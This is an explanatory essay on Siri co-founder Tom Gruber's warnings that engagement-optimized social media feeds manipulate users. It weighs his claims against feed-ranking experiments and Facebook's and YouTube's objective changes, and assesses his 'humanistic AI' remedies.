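# Tom Gruber on AI that manipulates people: engagement optimization, its harms and his remedy

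## Who Tom Gruber is and what he warns about

Tom Gruber (born 1959) is an American computer scientist and entrepreneur who co-founded the company behind Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's iPhones. Since 2019 he has warned that the AI systems behind social media already capture people's attention and steer their behavior, and that this harms users' mental health, their critical thinking and public debate. He blames the goal companies set for these systems, which is to keep people on the site regardless of how it affects them. He does not accuse the engineers of malice, and he thinks they could use the same technology to help people.

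### Career

Gruber studied psychology and computer science at Loyola University New Orleans, then earned a master's degree and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Massachusetts. His first AI program, which he dates to 1983, helped people who could not speak because of cerebral palsy or a similar condition. He described it in a keynote in Seoul, *What Can AI Do for Humanity?* (2019). A computer scanned through items on a screen, the user picked one by clicking or by sucking on a straw, and a speech synthesizer read out the result. Building a sentence letter by letter was slow, so Gruber added a model that predicted what the user was trying to say. By his account, children with severe cerebral palsy could then speak aloud for the first time. He judged the program by how quickly child and machine together could say what the child wanted to say, a measure he uses again in his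 later proposals.

From 1988 Gruber worked at Stanford University on ontologies, formal descriptions of a field's concepts that let different programs share knowledge. He later founded several software companies. In late 2007 he, Dag Kittlaus and Adam Cheyer decided to start Siri. Kittlaus came from the mobile phone industry and Cheyer from SRI, a research institute that had worked on digital assistants for the US military's research agency. Gruber became chief technology officer and head of design. Steve Jobs bought the company for Apple in 2010. The price was about $200 million, according to Willamette Week's *The Father of Siri Has Grown Wary of the Artificial Intelligence He Helped Create* (2020), which took the figure from Wired.

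The first Siri had little in common with the AI that Gruber now criticizes. In his keynote *AI, Big Data, and Humanity in 2024* (2024), he recalled that it ran on symbolic reasoning, in which programmers write out knowledge and rules by hand, and used online services that other companies had opened to outside software. Only the speech recognition learned from data, and deep learning, which trains large neural networks on huge collections of examples, came some years after the launch. His expertise is therefore in assistants, interfaces and running an AI product at scale. By his count, Siri reached a hundred million people in its second year.

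He stayed at Apple for eight years, leading a group that tried out new product ideas, and left in 2018. He then set up a consultancy, Humanistic AI, which mostly advises startups.

### The terms he uses

The attention economy consists of businesses that offer free services and earn money by selling their users' attention to advertisers. For example, when someone sits through an advertisement before a free cooking video, the advertiser pays the site for those seconds. Gruber's usual examples are Facebook, YouTube and Snapchat.

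Sites like these hold far more material than anyone could look through, so software called a recommendation system predicts how a person will respond to each item and chooses what to show next. When a cooking video ends and one about sharpening knives starts automatically, the system has picked it, perhaps because people with similar viewing histories kept watching.

Engagement means measurable activity on a service, such as time spent, clicks, comments and shares. A furious reply to a neighbor's post adds as much to a simple count of comments as a thank-you does.

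Gruber's most important term is the objective function, the score that a machine learning system is trained to raise. In his keynote *What AI and Big Data Can Do for Humanity* (2020), he gave the example of a program that sorts photographs. Engineers show the program a picture of a cat, and the objective function marks its answer as right or wrong. After millions of pictures, the learning procedure has produced a model that sorts photographs well. A computer must be able to calculate the score from data or a simulation, which rules out an instruction such as "do good". Engineers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal they cannot measure directly.

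With photographs, the proxy is very close to the goal, since the engineers wanted a program that labels cats correctly. Engagement is a less accurate measure of whether a service benefits its users. A person can spend three hours on a site and regret all of them, and a score based on time spent would still go up. Gruber's warning depends on the gap between engagement and benefit being large, and on a system with billions of users exploiting it in ways nobody intended.

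### His public statements, 2017 to 2025

Gruber's best-known talk, given at the TED conference in Vancouver in April 2017 while he was still at Apple, does not warn about AI that manipulates people. In it, Gruber (2017) introduced "humanistic AI", his name for AI designed to augment and collaborate with people instead of competing with or replacing them. He talked about a blind and quadriplegic friend who used Siri to run his social life, and imagined an AI memory that would retain everything its owner had read or heard. He spoke briefly about risk, saying that people could choose to build AI that competes with them or AI that augments them, and that a personal memory would have to stay private and secure. He did not mention social media or the competition for attention.

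The phrase "humanistic AI" soon met some skepticism. A June 2018 Washington Post article by Kirsten Ostherr, listed on the *Media + Press* page of Tom Gruber's website, quoted his use of the phrase to describe Siri. Its headline was "For Tech Companies, 'Humanism' Is An Empty Buzzword. It Doesn't Have To Be."

Gruber seems to have become interested in the theme of attention through Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against manipulative technology. According to *Our Tech Infrastructure Is Undermining Our Collective Intelligence*, on Gruber's website, the two met while rehearsing at that same TED conference. In his talk, Harris argued that technology companies compete with their own users for attention. Gruber committed to join his effort. According to *Tom Gruber*, a profile by the speaking agency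 Champions Speakers, his role as scientific adviser to the Center dates to 2019.

On June 25, 2019, in Seoul, Gruber first gave the warning in full, to more than 1,000 AI practitioners. The new part was his diagnosis that the objective function of social media is wrong because it leaves out the effect on users and on society. He also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks, "a distraction today". He told the audience that much of the material on social media and its effects came from the Center and "my friend Tristan Harris", so the two men are closer to one source than two on the facts of harm. Gruber draws on his own training for the engineering explanation.

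In February 2020 Willamette Week, a Portland newspaper, previewed a talk Gruber was due to give that April at TechfestNW, a technology conference. The article added his impatient response to the companies' excuses for not hiring more people to check content. He compared these excuses to car makers' complaints that air bags would ruin them. The pandemic pushed the conference back to December, and the paper published a revised version in November as *Your Phone Knows You Too Well. Tom Gruber Knows Why*. Willamette Week also runs TechfestNW, so both articles also promoted its own event.

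When Gruber gave the keynote on December 4, 2020, he also brought up the pandemic, telling viewers that misinformation on algorithm-driven social media was causing thousands of unnecessary deaths. He compared the situation to Frankenstein, with technology out of its makers' control, and recommended *The Social Dilemma*, a Netflix documentary about the Center's work.

Several later interviews are undated. In Endava's podcast *How can we ethically use data to put AI to good work?*, Gruber mentioned the language models GPT-3 and LaMDA as current, which suggests it was recorded in 2021 or 2022. He also made a new comparison there, to an unregulated oil industry that profits from what it extracts and leaves everyone else to bear the damage.

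Two business publications ran versions of what is plainly the same interview with Gruber, Matthews's shorter *What does Siri co-founder think about the future of AI?* and Business Age's longer *Siri creator Tom Gruber on the future of humanistic AI*. The interview probably dates from June 2022, when Champions Speakers interviewed him about the ethical risks of AI and the creation of Siri, subjects that both articles cover. Gruber had dismissed the fear of a machine like the Terminator in 2019. In this interview he called it "a real concern", but he still thought social media was the more pressing problem.

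The *Presentation Archive* on Tom Gruber's website has no entries between December 2020 and February 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT, although his agency's profile refers to 20 events in 2023. When he spoke in Amsterdam in February 2024, he had added fraud, cyberattacks, manipulated elections and biological weapons to his list of dangers, and he supported European regulation of AI. He now mentioned Facebook only in passing, as an example of a badly chosen objective.

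His address in Auckland that November, *From Siri to AI Agents and Beyond* (2024), was mainly about work. In it he raised a new question, whether organizations would use AI to automate jobs or to augment the people doing them. In May 2025 he turned to what individuals can do. In his commencement speech at Loyola, *Anxiety and Opportunity for College Graduates of 2025* (2025), he described a "crisis of knowing what to believe", in which social media had displaced respected sources of information, and urged graduates to "optimize your life for human agency". In another undated interview, *The evolution of humanistic AI*, which looks back on the years since 2022, he told Loflin and Agrawal that people had begun to treat AI as a social partner, and he worried about over-attachment.

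Gruber therefore warned about engagement optimization mainly from 2019 to about 2022. He has not withdrawn the warning, but since then it has been one of several concerns.

### His position as a witness

Gruber has credentials that most critics of social media lack. He trained in psychology and computer science, and he helped take an AI product from a team of 24 people to a mass market. According to *A Brief History of Tom* on his website, he was also a founding board member of the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings AI companies together with outside groups.

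But he did this work at Apple, which made its money mainly by selling devices. He told Business Age that Siri's founders chose Apple because it put the "customer first and economic success second". That background leaves him free to criticize the sale of attention, but it also means he watched the business from outside. His biographies mention no job at Facebook, YouTube, Snapchat or Twitter, though an older one on his website lists the social network LinkedIn among the companies he has advised. In his talks he relies on published figures and the Center's material, and offers no internal documents or measurements of his own. He also criticizes the feeds but says little about the phones people read them on, including the one he spent eight years improving.

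His commercial interests bear more on the remedy than on the warning. Humanistic AI is the name of his philosophy and also of his consultancy, so he sells advice on avoiding the problem he describes. Tom Gruber's website's *Advisory* page presents a portfolio of organizations that he has chosen, by his own account, because they use AI to benefit society. Several of them serve as the good examples in his talks:

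- Cognixion, which builds headsets that let people with severe speech impairments communicate through brain signals. Gruber was an early adviser and sits on its board.
- Mindstrong, which set out to predict episodes of serious mental illness from the way patients tap and scroll on their phones. He was a technical adviser.
- TRU LUV, which makes a self-care app that resembles a game. He advises it on its use of AI.

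Gruber was already advising both Mindstrong and TRU LUV in 2020, according to the dates in his agency's profile. He praised both in his TechfestNW keynote that year, introducing each as "a company called" by its name, without telling viewers about his own role. He did disclose an advisory role to Matthews, describing a firm that helps people speak as "one of the companies I advise". He is also co-founder and chief technology officer of LifeScore, whose music adapts to the listener's state. UX Magazine's *Forging Humanistic AI* lists him as Chief AI Strategy Officer of Sherpa.ai, a Spanish company that also appears in the portfolio.

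Because he joined these companies, his praise cannot substitute for independent evidence that their products work. This does not show that he is wrong about them, and he may well have joined because he already believed in what they were doing.

Gruber has given this warning in talks and interviews. His best-known research papers are about ontologies and sharing knowledge between programs. He appears to have published no papers on recommendation systems or their effects on users, so the evidence for his claims has to come from other people's research.

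## How a feed trained for engagement works against its users

In Seoul in 2019 and at TechfestNW in 2020, Gruber attributed social media's hold on people's time to the founders having machine learning and an enormous amount of data about behavior. He does not think they were brilliant designers, psychologists or con artists. In his account, the harm follows from the score they trained their systems to raise.

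### The argument step by step

Sites such as Facebook and YouTube record what people click, how they scroll and how long they look at a page, down to the millisecond. Gruber compares this to running daily psychology experiments on far more subjects than any published study has had. Each recorded response to an item gives the site a little evidence about what holds attention.

Engineers use these records to train the recommendation system, which selects posts for each user. According to the review *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, Twitter's 42 million daily users wrote about 400 million posts a day, while each read only a few hundred. The system needs a score for each post to rank them.

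Gruber says that score combines three metrics: the time people spend on the site, their clicks on things that might be ads, and anything they do that draws in other people, such as sharing a post. In Seoul he described the third as "spreading the virus to other carriers". He cites no company document for the list, and real systems use more metrics. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. These also measure activity, so his three metrics are a fair simplification.

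The system then improves by showing items, recording what people do, and raising its predictions for whatever kept them on the feed. Nobody has to program it with the fact that people enjoy gossip or crave approval. If posts that play on a group's prejudices hold readers longer, the system will rank similar posts higher, although it has no concept of prejudice. Gruber says feeds came to exploit tribalism and a vulnerability to addiction in this way. He calls the software behind them an "idiot savant", expert at manipulating attention and ignorant of everything else, including whether a post is true.

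The last step in Gruber's argument is that none of the three metrics measures whether people leave the site better informed, or more miserable, than when they arrived. He accepts that such effects are much harder to measure than clicks. He overstates slightly when he says that they appear "nowhere" in the objective, since some platforms survey their users or offer a "Do not recommend" button. But Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely receive such signals and that engagement remains the main target.

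### The comparison with a game

Gruber explains the result by comparing a feed to a program that plays chess or Go. The program estimates how likely each move is to lead to victory and plays the best one. A recommendation system similarly chooses the post most likely to increase engagement, with the user as its opponent. A Go program can practice by playing billions of games against itself, but a feed has to practice on real people. Gruber thinks that billions of daily users give the feed enough data "to win the game with overwhelming force".

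The comparison with chess shows how a narrow program can beat people at one task without understanding anything else. It describes the interests of the user and the site less well, because in chess one player can win only if the other loses. When someone watches a recommended video about a leaking tap and then fixes the tap, both the person and the site benefit. Their interests conflict when the person spends time on the site that they would rather have spent elsewhere. Gruber says that the average YouTube session on a phone lasts about an hour, but that average does not show how many people regretted the time.

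Gruber thinks the harm is unintended, because engineers are just building models that meet their employers' targets. His example is Facebook's 2017 campaign to "bring the world closer together" by getting more people to join groups. The company trained its system to increase the number who joined, and the score didn't measure whether a group was good for its members.

In the same talk, Gruber says that the Center for Humane Technology had told Facebook and Google about these effects, so "unintended" is a generous word for what happened later. A company that keeps the same objective after such a warning is accepting a side effect it knows about, even if it never wanted the effect.

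### A worked example

The following formula is an illustration. Neither Gruber nor any company has published it. Suppose that a site gives each video a score:

score = expected minutes watched + 50 × chance of an ad click + 40 × chance of a share

It has room for one recommendation and two candidates, an accurate explainer and a conspiracy video.

| Video | Expected minutes | Chance of an ad click | Chance of a share | Score |
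|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate explainer | 4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 4 + 1 + 0.4 = 5.4 |
| Conspiracy video | 7 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 7 + 1.5 + 2 = 10.5 |

The site shows the conspiracy video, which scores 5.1 points higher than the other. Viewing time accounts for 3 of those points, sharing for 1.6 and ads for 0.5, so the video would win even if the site earned nothing from clicks on ads. The score does not include accuracy, so if the video's maker added three more false claims and viewers responded in the same way, it would still be 10.5.

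### Where his facts come from

Gruber supports this argument with a few factual claims. Most have a real source, but several of the sources don't fully support what he says.

The claim that 70% of YouTube viewing comes from recommendations originated with Neal Mohan, then the company's chief product officer, at a trade show in January 2018. The figure describes how people reached the videos they watched, and some of them would have found the same videos anyway. Gruber went further in Seoul when he said that the algorithms "caused" this viewing.

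Gruber's claim that 90% of the videos YouTube recommended on the shape of the Earth called it flat appears to come from AlgoTransparency, a project by the former YouTube engineer Guillaume Chaslot. Gruber pointed viewers to its website in 2020. Chaslot's software ran a search, followed the recommendations from the results and counted the videos that came up most often. These counts are evidence of what YouTube offered to someone who had already asked about a flat Earth. They cannot support Gruber's remark that the material people watch for hundreds of millions of hours a day "is telling us that the Earth is flat", since very few of those hours can have been spent on this subject.

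The figure is also old. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a review of research on radicalization, describes early audits in which YouTube led viewers toward more extreme channels. It also describes later evidence that YouTube began to discourage extreme content in some contexts after changes around 2019. Milli and colleagues cite other research that found people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

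In the MIT study of false news, published in Science in 2018, Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral traced about 126,000 stories that spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. They found that people were 70% more likely to retweet false stories than true ones, and the difference remained when they removed automated accounts. This is good evidence for what Gruber calls "our human weakness for gossip". It is not evidence that "dumb AI" favors false news, because the researchers studied sharing by people, and Twitter did not introduce a ranking algorithm until 2016. Gruber's inference that a system trained on shares will promote whatever people share is plausible, but the paper does not test it.

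Gruber's story about new mothers resembles the experience of Renée DiResta, a researcher who says Facebook suggested anti-vaccine groups to her after she joined parenting groups. Her experience shows that the system could do this, but not how often it did. Gruber adds that Facebook fixed the problem after the publicity.

He then links such recommendations to anti-vaccine misinformation, which he says the World Health Organization named one of the top ten threats to global health. The WHO's 2019 list actually named "vaccine hesitancy", meaning reluctance or refusal to vaccinate when vaccines are available. The WHO attributed this to complacency and inconvenience as well as lack of confidence. It also cautioned that hesitancy did not explain all of the 30% rise in measles cases, a figure Gruber quotes without the caution. Gruber himself added the claim that recommendation engines drove much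 of the misinformation.

The psychologist Jean Twenge and three colleagues carried out the study of half a million American teenagers by combining two large surveys with national suicide statistics. Gruber's figure of a 58% rise in serious depression matches their result for girls, but the rise for all teenagers was smaller. He said that these trends correlate "incredibly well" with time online, but on the cause he said only that social media "just might be contributing". In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, working partly from the same surveys, calculated that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in teenagers' well-being. Surveys like these also cannot show whether time online makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers spend more time online.

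### What engagement ranking selects

Experiments on real feeds test the mechanism more directly. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected, for each one, the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. The users rated the tweets in random order, without knowing which group each came from.

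The tweets that the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. A standard deviation measures how much something normally varies, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium. Users said that the algorithm's tweets made them feel worse about the other side. They also rated its political tweets as less worth seeing than those in the chronological set, by 0.18 SD. Gruber's argument depends on this gap between what engages users and what benefits them, but the gap was largely confined to politics. Across all subjects, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, which made them feel a little happier as well as angrier.

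Milli and colleagues also sorted the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see. That feed contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common as before.

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. Posts from the accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30), while the posts that the algorithm moved up the feed tended slightly to go against them (−0.15).

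Epstein and colleagues propose that the mismatch arises because people reply to posts they disagree with. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A user who argues with an irritating post may therefore be shown more like it. This fits Gruber's account closely, since the system would be exploiting a habit that nobody chose as a target. Epstein and colleagues have not yet tested the explanation causally, and the mismatch was much weaker for Republicans than for Democrats.

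### Whether the feed changes people

Gruber also claims that feeds control behavior and damage public debate, but the evidence for this is more mixed. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to replace some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent substantially less time on both platforms, which supports the claim that the algorithms hold attention. But over three months, neither their political attitudes nor their dislike of the other party changed significantly. They also saw more material from untrustworthy sources, the opposite of what Gruber's account would predict.

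Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. But Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the experiment, partly to suppress false claims of voter fraud. In separate data, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% around the same time, so much of the difference between the feeds may have been temporary.

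The episode also counts against Gruber's 2020 statement that machines, not people, govern these systems. Meta's staff reduced misinformation when Meta wanted them to. The company later withdrew the measures, and some employees have said it did so for the sake of growth.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why switching an algorithm off might change so little. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. Moving the other way did not change people's views. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept seeing those activists' posts after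 it was switched off.

If that is right, Guess and colleagues tested whether an algorithm's effects wear off, and a null result does not show that it had none. The explanation is uncertain because the quarter of users who had chosen a chronological feed may differ from the rest in ways the researchers could not observe. Even so, this is the best evidence here that a commercial feed can steer opinion. It does not isolate engagement as the cause, since the owner's preferences may also shape what X promotes. Neither dislike of the other party nor well-being changed in either group.

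### Experiments that rerank the feed

Two other teams used browser extensions to reorder feeds without the platforms' help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds.

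People who saw fewer of these posts ended up 2.1 points warmer toward the other party than the comparison group, on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. So the order of a feed can affect how people feel about each other, at least for a week. But the hostile posts attracted no more engagement than other political posts, which weakens Gruber's claim that the metrics reward outrage. Removing most of them from view did not significantly change how much people used X.

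*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test. For six months around the same election, the researchers assigned 9,386 adults to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit. One alternative promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from credible sources. On average, the five alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party by 1.5 points out of 100. The effect is small, but the extension that changed the feeds worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media on their phones.

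The researchers found no effect on well-being, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the sites. This weakens Gruber's claim that the ranking itself harms mental health but does not refute it, because the participants were adults, while his strongest concern is for teenagers, and everyone in the experiment kept using social media. Gauthier and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people left Facebook altogether, a larger change than reordering posts, and became less politically polarized.

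The effect on time spent is harder to reconcile with the idea that AI has already won the contest for attention. The alternative feeds reduced use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes. On X, people spent 0.32 minutes a day longer with the alternative feeds than with the company's own.

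## What Gruber proposes instead

The researchers in those experiments used browser extensions to reorder feeds from outside, but Gruber wants the companies to change the score itself. In Seoul, he urged engineers to "build the human benefit into the objective function from the beginning", instead of training a system for engagement and patching the damage later.

Gruber said that this would be hard engineering but would need no breakthrough in AI, because the system "does not have to know the difference between right and wrong" and engineers only have to point it toward human benefit. If feeds learned to exploit gossip without understanding it, as his account suggests, then a feed given a better score to maximize could learn what leaves people better off in the same way. But somebody still has to turn "better off" into a number, and at TechfestNW Gruber himself asked how anyone would teach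 a machine that a recommendation will cause harm.

### Joint performance

Gruber prefers to measure joint performance, meaning how well a person and a machine do a task together. His example is medical images. Engineers usually train a program on slides that experts have labeled, score it on its errors and then compare it with doctors. If they score the doctor and the program as a pair, they can train the program to do what doctors do badly, such as finding a few isolated cells among millions. The doctor, who is better at spotting false alarms, rejects the program's mistakes. A program that raised many false alarms would do worse than doctors when tested alone, but might be excellent when used with one.

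His 1983 communication aid followed the same principle. He judged it by how fast the child and the program worked together, not by how often the program guessed wrong. This led his research toward models fitted to individual children, which worked better than generic ones.

The evidence on such partnerships is mixed. In 2016 Dayong Wang and colleagues combined a program's readings of lymph node slides with a pathologist's and cut the pathologist's error rate by about 85%. But they combined the readings after the program was trained, so they did not test Gruber's idea of training it to improve the pair's joint performance. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help where people alone were better than the AI, which is true of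 fewer tasks each year.

Joint performance is also a better measure for a tool than for a feed. A child using the communication aid wants to say something and knows whether she has said it, while someone scrolling through Facebook may have no task. Gruber suggests other approaches for feeds and games. He told Endava that a games console could monitor a player's pupils, heart rate and tone of voice for signs of an addictive trance, and that the game could have the player's well-being as a second goal. However, a racing heart can be a sign of delight as well as compulsion, and a console that tracks pupils collects more intimate data than a feed does.

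He also wanted recommendation systems to consider a video's content, such as whether it promotes a conspiracy theory. He called it "a silly excuse" for companies to say their AI was not good enough, since they had the money and staff to improve it. Progress in AI has strengthened this argument. For example, Piccardi and colleagues used an ordinary language model to identify hostile political posts.

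### Adding benefit to the score

The worked example from the previous section shows what a benefit term would do. The formula is again an illustration and not Gruber's own:

new score = old score + λ × benefit

Benefit is a rating of how much the video helps or harms the viewer, and λ (lambda) is the weight the company gives that rating. A minute of viewing counts as one point, so λ is the number of minutes the company would give up for one unit of benefit. Suppose the accurate explainer rates +1 and the conspiracy video −2.

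| λ | Accurate explainer (5.4 + λ) | Conspiracy video (10.5 − 2λ) | The site shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4 | 10.5 | Conspiracy video |
| 1 | 6.4 | 8.5 | Conspiracy video |
| 1.7 | 7.1 | 7.1 | Either (a tie) |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.5 | Accurate explainer |

The order reverses once λ exceeds 1.7. A company that set λ at 1 could truthfully say it optimized for well-being and still show this viewer the conspiracy video. Above 1.7, the site loses three expected minutes of viewing each time it makes the swap. Gruber accepts that losses like this are unavoidable. When he discussed adding a rule against gender bias to a decision system, he said the result would be a "suboptimal achievement of some other objective".

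The ratings also have to be accurate. Suppose the site surveys its viewers, and those who enjoyed the conspiracy video rate it +1, the same as the explainer. The explainer then scores 5.4 + λ and the conspiracy video 10.5 + λ, so the conspiracy video stays 5.1 points ahead however large λ is. If the ratings reflected part of the harm and put the conspiracy video at 0, λ would have to exceed 5.1 for the explainer to rank higher, which is three times the original threshold.

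### What happened when Facebook and YouTube changed their objectives

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. The company's researchers had reviewed evidence that people tend to feel better after exchanging messages and comments with friends and worse after scrolling passively. This was close to what Gruber asks for, because Facebook was changing the feed's objective and gave users' welfare as the reason.

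Facebook then needed something it could count, so it gave interactions point values. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, a like earned one point, a reaction such as an angry face earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. A furious comment could earn as much as a friendly one. The company's own researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". One European political party estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Staff proposed removing a boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but according to an internal memo, Zuckerberg would not accept a material loss in the new metric.

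The documents also describe a less public motive, a decline in users' comments and posts. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. But the company had repeated the mistake Gruber sees in its 2017 campaign to get people into groups. It counted an activity that often goes with benefit to users, then trained its system to produce that activity.

A narrower correction worked better. Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that posts attracting angry-face reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and in September 2020 the company cut the weight of that reaction to zero. According to documents reported by the Washington Post, users then saw less misinformation and were just as active as before.

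YouTube uses something closer to the benefit rating in the example. In a 2021 blog post, Cristos Goodrow, then head of its recommendation system, wrote that the company asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counts time spent on four- and five-star videos as "valued watchtime". Most people never fill in a survey, so a model predicts their ratings. This method can detect viewing that people regret, but it still counts a flat-Earth video as valued when a convinced flat-Earther gives it five stars.

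YouTube dealt with that problem separately. In January 2019, five months before Gruber complained in Seoul about flat-Earth recommendations, the company announced that it would recommend fewer such videos. Human raters judged a sample, and YouTube used their judgments to train a model. By December, YouTube reported, Americans were spending 70% less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. The figure is the company's own, but it supports Gruber's view that companies can make these systems take account of content when they want to.

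### The double bottom line

According to *Humanistic AI*, a page on Gruber's website, the score that engineers write reflects targets that executives set and pass down through management and pay. Gruber therefore wants companies to adopt a double bottom line, with measured targets for both profit and human impact and rewards for employees who meet both. "You can literally engineer those two bottom lines into your equations," he told Matthews.

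His example in Seoul was Chey Tae-won, chairman of the Korean conglomerate SK Group, whose telecom subsidiary hosted the conference. Chey holds that companies pursuing social value gain loyal customers and long-term growth. But SK's accounts show how easily a company can make its social value look large. When its chip maker, SK Hynix, reported about 9.5 trillion won of social value for 2018, nearly all of it came from wages, taxes and dividends, which a profitable manufacturer pays anyway.

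Gruber writes in *Guiding Principles For a Career* that during his time at Apple, everyone worked to help people "live a better day", and staff could judge each feature and bug fix by that aim. But they relied on their own judgment, and no staff could review every post in a feed that way.

### Users and advertisers

Gruber came closest to saying that AI should serve users ahead of advertisers when he said in Amsterdam that companies that care about markets instead of individuals will build AI that "optimizes for market extraction". The case for putting users first follows more directly from his three metrics, since one of them counts clicks on ads, and a mistaken click earns the site money without benefiting the user. He told Willamette Week that Facebook adjusted its AI to make people confuse advertising with news.

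In his 2025 blog post *And now, a word from our sponsor*, the marketing writer Seth Godin argues that ad-funded companies have an incentive to give people barely enough to keep them watching the ads. He contrasts this with classified ads, which readers go looking for. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, calls the advertiser "a second customer" in a comment on the arrival of ads in ChatGPT.

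A self-described advocate for the advertising industry, writing in the newsletter Big Technology, replies that people understand this trade and can freely accept it, as long as the brands keep their promises. That is a fair defense of an ad before a cooking video, but it works less well for an ad that looks like news or a feed whose scoring its users have never seen.

Gruber has been inconsistent about whether the business model has to change. His website says, "The problem starts with the business models of the attention economy". In Seoul he dismissed the idea of killing the model, saying "you can't do that". Perhaps he was naming the cause on the website and telling a room of engineers what they could change. But the business model limits his remedy, since a company that depends on advertising has a reason to keep λ low.

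Removing the ads might not be enough either, since the conspiracy video in the worked example would still win without them. Tristan Harris said in a question-and-answer session for the Center for Humane Technology that social media companies wanted to dominate the market for attention as well as make a profit.

### The companies he held up as models

Gruber also argues that a company can "do well by doing good" with an ordinary single bottom line, because people will pay for help with problems such as growing old at home. The companies he praised provide little evidence for this so far.

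Gruber said in Seoul that Mindstrong's phone-based AI could predict psychiatric crises "very accurately". His evidence was one patient, who went into the hospital after a warning and had her breakdown there, where staff could treat her. A 2018 study by the company's founder, Paul Dagum, matched the phone use of 27 young adults to their scores on cognitive tests, which is very different from predicting a breakdown. Mindstrong raised about $160 million, moved into online therapy and closed in 2023. Another mental health company, SonderMind, bought its technology. Gruber's website still calls Mindstrong "a fabulous example of Humanistic AI". The company could have failed for many reasons, but it did not show that doing good is profitable.

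Gruber cites downloads of TRU LUV's #SelfCare app, 2 million in 2020 and over 4 million on his website. Downloads show that people were curious about an app designed for compassion, but not whether it helped them. Migraine.ai set out to predict migraines from selfie videos and turned to COVID screening during the pandemic. Gruber says it predicted migraines better than people can, but he gives no figures.

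### Big Mother

Gruber uses the name Big Mother, a play on George Orwell's Big Brother, for a personal AI that would use what it has learned about its owner's weaknesses to protect and help her. He compared it to a bear guarding her cubs. In Amsterdam he stressed that it should shield people from others who use AI against them. In his example for Endava, the AI would stop a grandmother from giving her bank account number to a swindler. It could also advise its owner on what deserves her attention, given her goals.

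This part of the remedy does not depend on Facebook changing its score. An assistant that worked for the user could reorder her feed on her own device, much as the researchers' browser extensions did. But it would have to see nearly everything she reads and writes, so whoever controlled it would be ideally placed to spy on her. According to UX Magazine, Gruber has worked with Sherpa.ai on federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting everyone's data in one place. That helps with privacy, but an assistant could keep her data secret and still steer her toward a sponsor's products.

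An AI that nudges people toward health is still controlling their behavior. Gruber acknowledges the resemblance to social media, and proposes testing nudges on large numbers of people to find out which ones work, "just like we do with social media". He replies that the AI would help people do "what they actually want to do", which is to take better care of themselves. This is convincing for a smoker who has asked for help with quitting, but less so when the system guesses at the wish or creates it. The Shorenstein Center's *From Attention Merchants to Intention Architects* warns of AI that shapes what people want to see "before we know we want it". Comparing the AI to a mother makes this problem worse, because mothers overrule their children. Gruber's later remark to Loflin and Agrawal about "keeping humans in the driver's seat" is a better fit for adults.

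Gruber does not make the stronger reply that the owner could choose the goal in advance, recognize every nudge and switch it off. An alarm clock also changes behavior, but people don't object because they set it themselves. Nudges may also be weaker than Gruber hopes. In 2022 Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 studies and found a moderate average effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues then corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results and found no good evidence of an overall effect.

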